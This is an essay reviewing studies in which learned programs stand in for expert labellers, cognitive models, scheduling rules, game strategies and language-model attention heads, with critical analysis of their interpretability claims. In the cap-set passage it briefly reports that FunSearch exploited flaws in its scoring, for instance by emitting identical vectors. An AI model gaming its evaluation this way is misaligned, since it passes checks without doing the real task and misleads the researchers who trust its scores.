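Biologists who label the same video of mice often disagree. In *Interpreting Expert Annotation Differences in Animal Behavior*, Tjandrasuwita, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to find out what each person was looking for. Nine experts had independently labelled ten videos of ten minutes each. For each expert, the researchers used NEAR, the search method behind the sniffing program, to find a separate program that imitates that expert's labels.

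The simplest of these programs picks one measurement, such as a mouse's speed, and adds up its values from five seconds before a frame to five seconds after it. The weight of each moment follows a curve:

$$\psi(x) = e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{s/w}\right)^2}\cos(wx)$$

Here *x* is the time from the frame, scaled so that five seconds equals π. A larger ratio *s*/*w* makes the weight fade more slowly, and a larger *w* makes it swing faster between positive and negative. With *s* = *w* = 2, the weight is 1 at the frame, 0 at 1.25 seconds away and −0.29 at 2.5 seconds away. A program that applies this curve to speed responds more strongly to a short burst than to steady running. The curve can have a different shape before and after the frame.

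A plot of the curve shows which moments count, and the researchers argue that it is easier to read than a neural network's weights. They write that experts found the programs interpretable but report no test of this. They also print the programs for two annotators side by side but do not describe how the annotators differ.

Some of the differences between programs may not come from differences between annotators. NEAR can find different programs in different runs, and one person may label the same video differently on another day. Training two programs on the same expert's labels would show how large these effects are.

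Programs that combined two curves had the highest F1 score for telling interaction from no interaction. For aggression, a decision tree with a single question did about as well. The training algorithm chose that question from 135 measurements that the researchers had already smoothed over time, so people had done part of the work.

### Grouping behaviour without labels

Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neurosymbolic Encoders*, trained their system without labels. It compresses a short recording of two mice into a few numbers, from which a neural network tries to reconstruct the movements. Another neural network calculates most of these numbers, but a program supplies one yes-or-no value, and so sorts the recordings into two groups by a rule that people can read.

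For each frame, one of the learned programs calculates

```
(−6.3·speed − 8.3) × (0.04·distance − 9.1)
```

where `speed` is the resident mouse's speed and `distance` runs from its nose to the intruder's tail. The program averages the results over 21 frames and checks whether the average exceeds −7. A neuroscientist who examined the groups concluded that the mice were interacting in one and not in the other, and that the division depended on distance.

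The arithmetic supports that reading. If the resident's speed stays constant, the cut-off is an average distance of about 249 for a stationary mouse and about 230 at a speed of 10. Speed changes this cut-off only slightly, although it gives more weight to the frames in which the mouse moves fast. A threshold on distance alone might have worked nearly as well, but the researchers report no such comparison.

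The researchers compared the groups with labels from human experts, using a score that is 0 if the groups are unrelated to the labels and 1 if they match perfectly. The program scored 0.42 and the best neural method 0.12. The neural methods did no better when given the measurements that experts had chosen for the program's language. This is one of the few comparisons that separate the effect of a program's form from that of the knowledge built into it, and here the form made the difference. On basketball data, however, neither programs nor neural methods scored above 0.04.

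Three programs together produce eight groups. The neuroscientist found these harder to interpret but recognised four kinds of behaviour, including tail sniffing. Biologists already knew these behaviours, so the programs revealed no new distinctions.

### Programs as theories of learning

Psychologists have long written small programs by hand to describe how people and animals learn from rewards. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch to look for such programs automatically in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*. For each of three species, the programs they found predicted choices better than the best handmade models. They call these programs readily interpretable, although they selected the final ones mostly for accuracy, according to a thread announcing the work, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025).

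A larger study by an overlapping team made simplicity an explicit goal. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, first had a language model evolve programs for accuracy alone, then had it shorten them while keeping at least 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the best program's advantage over the hand-made model. The table shows how well the most accurate programs predicted the choices of subjects not used in the search. The figures are differences, in percentage points, in the average probability that a model gave to the subjects' actual choices.

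| Task | Program compared with hand-made model | Program compared with neural network |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing among four options | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats choosing between two ports | +0.5 | No significant difference |
| Flies choosing between two odours | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Monkeys choosing among three pictures | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Rats in a two-step task | +1.4 | +0.2 |

According to Kasenberg and colleagues, earlier searches with language models, including the one by Castro and colleagues, had not matched neural networks at this. But the programs in the table are too long and repetitive to read easily. Their Halstead effort, which estimates how hard code is to understand from counts of its operations and variables, was about 13 times that of the hand-made models.

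The shortest programs scored only about 60 per cent as high as the hand-made models, and most of the shortened programs still predicted better. The researchers found the shortest programs easy to understand but often could not fully understand those that kept 90 per cent of the advantage, so the programs that matched the neural networks were not the readable ones.

The shorter programs led to new ideas. In the task for people, each choice earns between 1 and 100 points. A standard theory holds that a person's estimate of an option's value moves part of the way towards each new reward. The learned programs suggest instead that the latest reward replaces the old estimate of the chosen option, while the estimates for the other options drift towards the recent average reward.

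The two theories make opposite predictions. Suppose Ann and Ben both value an option at 50 and choose it twice. Ann earns 80 and then 40, and Ben earns 20 and then 40. If each estimate moves 30 per cent of the way to the new reward, Ann ends at 53.3 and Ben at 40.7, so Ann is more likely than Ben to choose the option again. If the latest reward replaces the estimate, both end at 40, but Ann's estimates of the other options have drifted towards a higher average, so she is more likely than Ben to switch. The researchers designed a separate statistical test and found the second pattern in the data.

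Although they were experts and the code was short and well commented, they missed this rule on first reading because the programs appeared to use the standard gradual update. They did not discover that simple replacement was enough until they automatically removed parts of the programs and measured which ones mattered.

In two of the programs, the habit of repeating a choice disappears after a single different choice. This implies that, beyond a certain point, the longer people had been choosing an option, the less likely they are to return to it. Standard models predict the opposite, but the data again matched the programs. In the monkey task, eight of nine programs tracked the appeal of a new picture separately from its expected reward. Earlier models had mostly combined the two.

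These are the strongest cases of insight from learned programs, because the researchers used their interpretations of the programs to make predictions that could have failed. However, the team that built the tool ran the checks, and did so on existing data. Kasenberg and colleagues describe the programs as hypotheses and say the ultimate test is predicting the results of very different experiments.

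A simpler kind of model might also have been enough. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* that networks with one to four units often outperform classical cognitive models. Researchers can study a network that small directly. Comparing such networks with the short programs on the same data, and asking researchers what they learned from each, would show how much the code adds.

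### Mathematics and equations

Mathematicians can check a finding without relying on anyone's interpretation of the program. FunSearch was used to look for the largest possible cap sets, which are collections of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It wrote programs that rank the points in the order to try adding them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that FunSearch's users noticed symmetries in the code of some high-scoring programs and then restricted the search to symmetric solutions.

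A computer can check that a finished set has no three points in a line, so the result holds even if the researchers misunderstood the code. A list of points would be just as valid, but Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the project, considers the programs far richer in concepts than a list of numbers. The researchers also found that FunSearch had exploited flaws in the scoring, for example by producing identical vectors.

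Symbolic regression produces a formula, which is usually shorter than a program. In physics, researchers often test it on textbook equations. These tests show whether a method can recover a known law, but they don't produce new physics.

LaSR's scaling law for language models is a more ambitious case, because nobody knew the formula in advance. Chaudhuri, who reports the discovery in his survey, helped develop LaSR. A good fit to existing models is weak evidence for such a law, since very different formulas can give similar values over a limited range. For example, 2 + 2/√*x* and 4/*x*^0.13 both equal 4 at *x* = 1 and about 2.2 at *x* = 100, but at *x* = 10,000 the first gives 2.0 and the second 1.2. The law would need to predict the performance of models outside the range used to find it, and do so better than a simpler formula.

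Kasenberg and colleagues searched for whole programs because they saw two limits in symbolic regression. People have to supply a library of functions to build formulas from, and the method cannot be applied directly to hidden quantities, such as how much a person values an option.

### Factory schedules

In job-shop scheduling, each job is a series of operations on particular machines, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The programs in *Scheduling That Speaks* switch between five priority rules that factories already use. The table shows how much longer their schedules take than the best known ones, for four of the 16 problem sizes.

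| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Learned program | Best neural scheduler | Exact solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.02% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 15 | 15.5% | 5.8% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

The programs beat the best single rule at every size, so the extra complexity improved the results. They also beat a small neural network that switched between the same five rules. But the best published neural scheduler did better at 13 of the 16 sizes, and the exact solver did better at all but the largest.

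The comparison shows little about what a factory manager would gain from reading the programs, because the researchers trained a new one for every problem. Each program helps to solve one set of jobs and may not be a rule anyone could reuse. The benchmarks also specify every job and its duration in advance, so a manager could run the exact solver for an hour and follow its schedule. A readable rule would be more useful when jobs arrive unexpectedly, but testing that would require running the programs on problems they were not trained on.

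The paper's example of "policy verification" is a plot of 20,000 sampled decisions, in which the situations that call for each rule form clusters. The plot is only an illustration and does not prove anything about the schedules. The researchers have tested the programs only on benchmarks, not with people.

### Strategies for players

In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) aim to learn game strategies that a player can understand and use to play better. This goal is close to Michie's ultra-strong test. They used inductive logic programming to learn chess rules from 1,297 moves by beginners and tested the rules on 100 more.

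The learned rules came closer to the beginners' moves than random play did, as measured with the chess engine Stockfish, but that is a low bar. The paper's example of a readable rule describes a fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once, but the researchers wrote that rule themselves from the chess literature. Even rules that imitated beginners perfectly would describe how beginners play and not how to improve, though a coach might use them to spot bad habits.

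They also trained a neural network to write programs for KAREL, the grid world used to test LEAPS. The network matched or beat LEAPS on five of six tasks, trying 28 to 63 programs per task, compared with 295 to 30,278 for LEAPS. This is progress in finding programs, but Krishnan and colleagues have not yet tested whether players understand the strategies or benefit from them.

### Programs that describe a language model

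Programs can also be used to study a neural network, as when Hayes and colleagues replaced a language model's attention heads with Python programs. A second language model wrote each program from a summary of one head's attention on simple children's stories, then revised it once using information about where it did best and worst. For each head, the researchers chose the best match from all the programs written for the first model.

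The final library contains one program for each of the 1,664 heads in four models, and cost about $150 to produce. To score a match, the researchers compare the head's attention *A* with the program's prediction *Â* for every pair of words:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum \min(A,\hat A)}{\sum \max(A,\hat A)}$$

Suppose a head gives one word 0.8 of its attention and another word 0.2, while the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The score is the sum of the smaller values (0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8) divided by the sum of the larger ones (0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2), or 67 per cent. A score of 60 per cent means the program puts a quarter of the attention on the wrong words.

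A substantial fraction of attention heads scored below 60 per cent even with their best program. GPT-2's average is 69 per cent in the main text but 61 per cent in the appendix. In BERT, an older model whose heads can also attend to later words, most heads matched their programs poorly.

The researchers conclude that their method can almost completely capture the role of up to 30 to 40 per cent of attention heads, the share that programs could replace without hurting question answering. That conclusion is too strong, because many of the best-matched heads seem to do little except attend to the first word of the text. Deleting the most dispensable heads also worked as well as replacing them, so those heads needed no program.

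In GPT-2 and the largest model, Llama-3B, replacing attention heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting the heads at every level tested, so some programs preserve something the model uses. Programs of the wrong type did far worse than deletion, raising perplexity more than tenfold when they replaced only 5 to 10 per cent of the heads.

The programs also cover only part of what a head does. They predict which words it draws on, while the original network still determines what information it takes from them. The rest of the language model is unchanged. Someone who read all the programs would learn which words some heads draw on, but not how the model arrives at an answer.

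### Signs of routine use

None of these reports describes people relying on a learned program in their everyday work. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues came closest to supporting this by adding their programs to Bento, an existing tool for analysing animal behaviour, but they give no usage figures.

In a system that trains behaviour classifiers, experts normally write small programs that give the classifier extra training signals. Zhan and colleagues found that one learned program worked about as well as ten written by experts. Using a learned program could save the experts time even if nobody ever read it.
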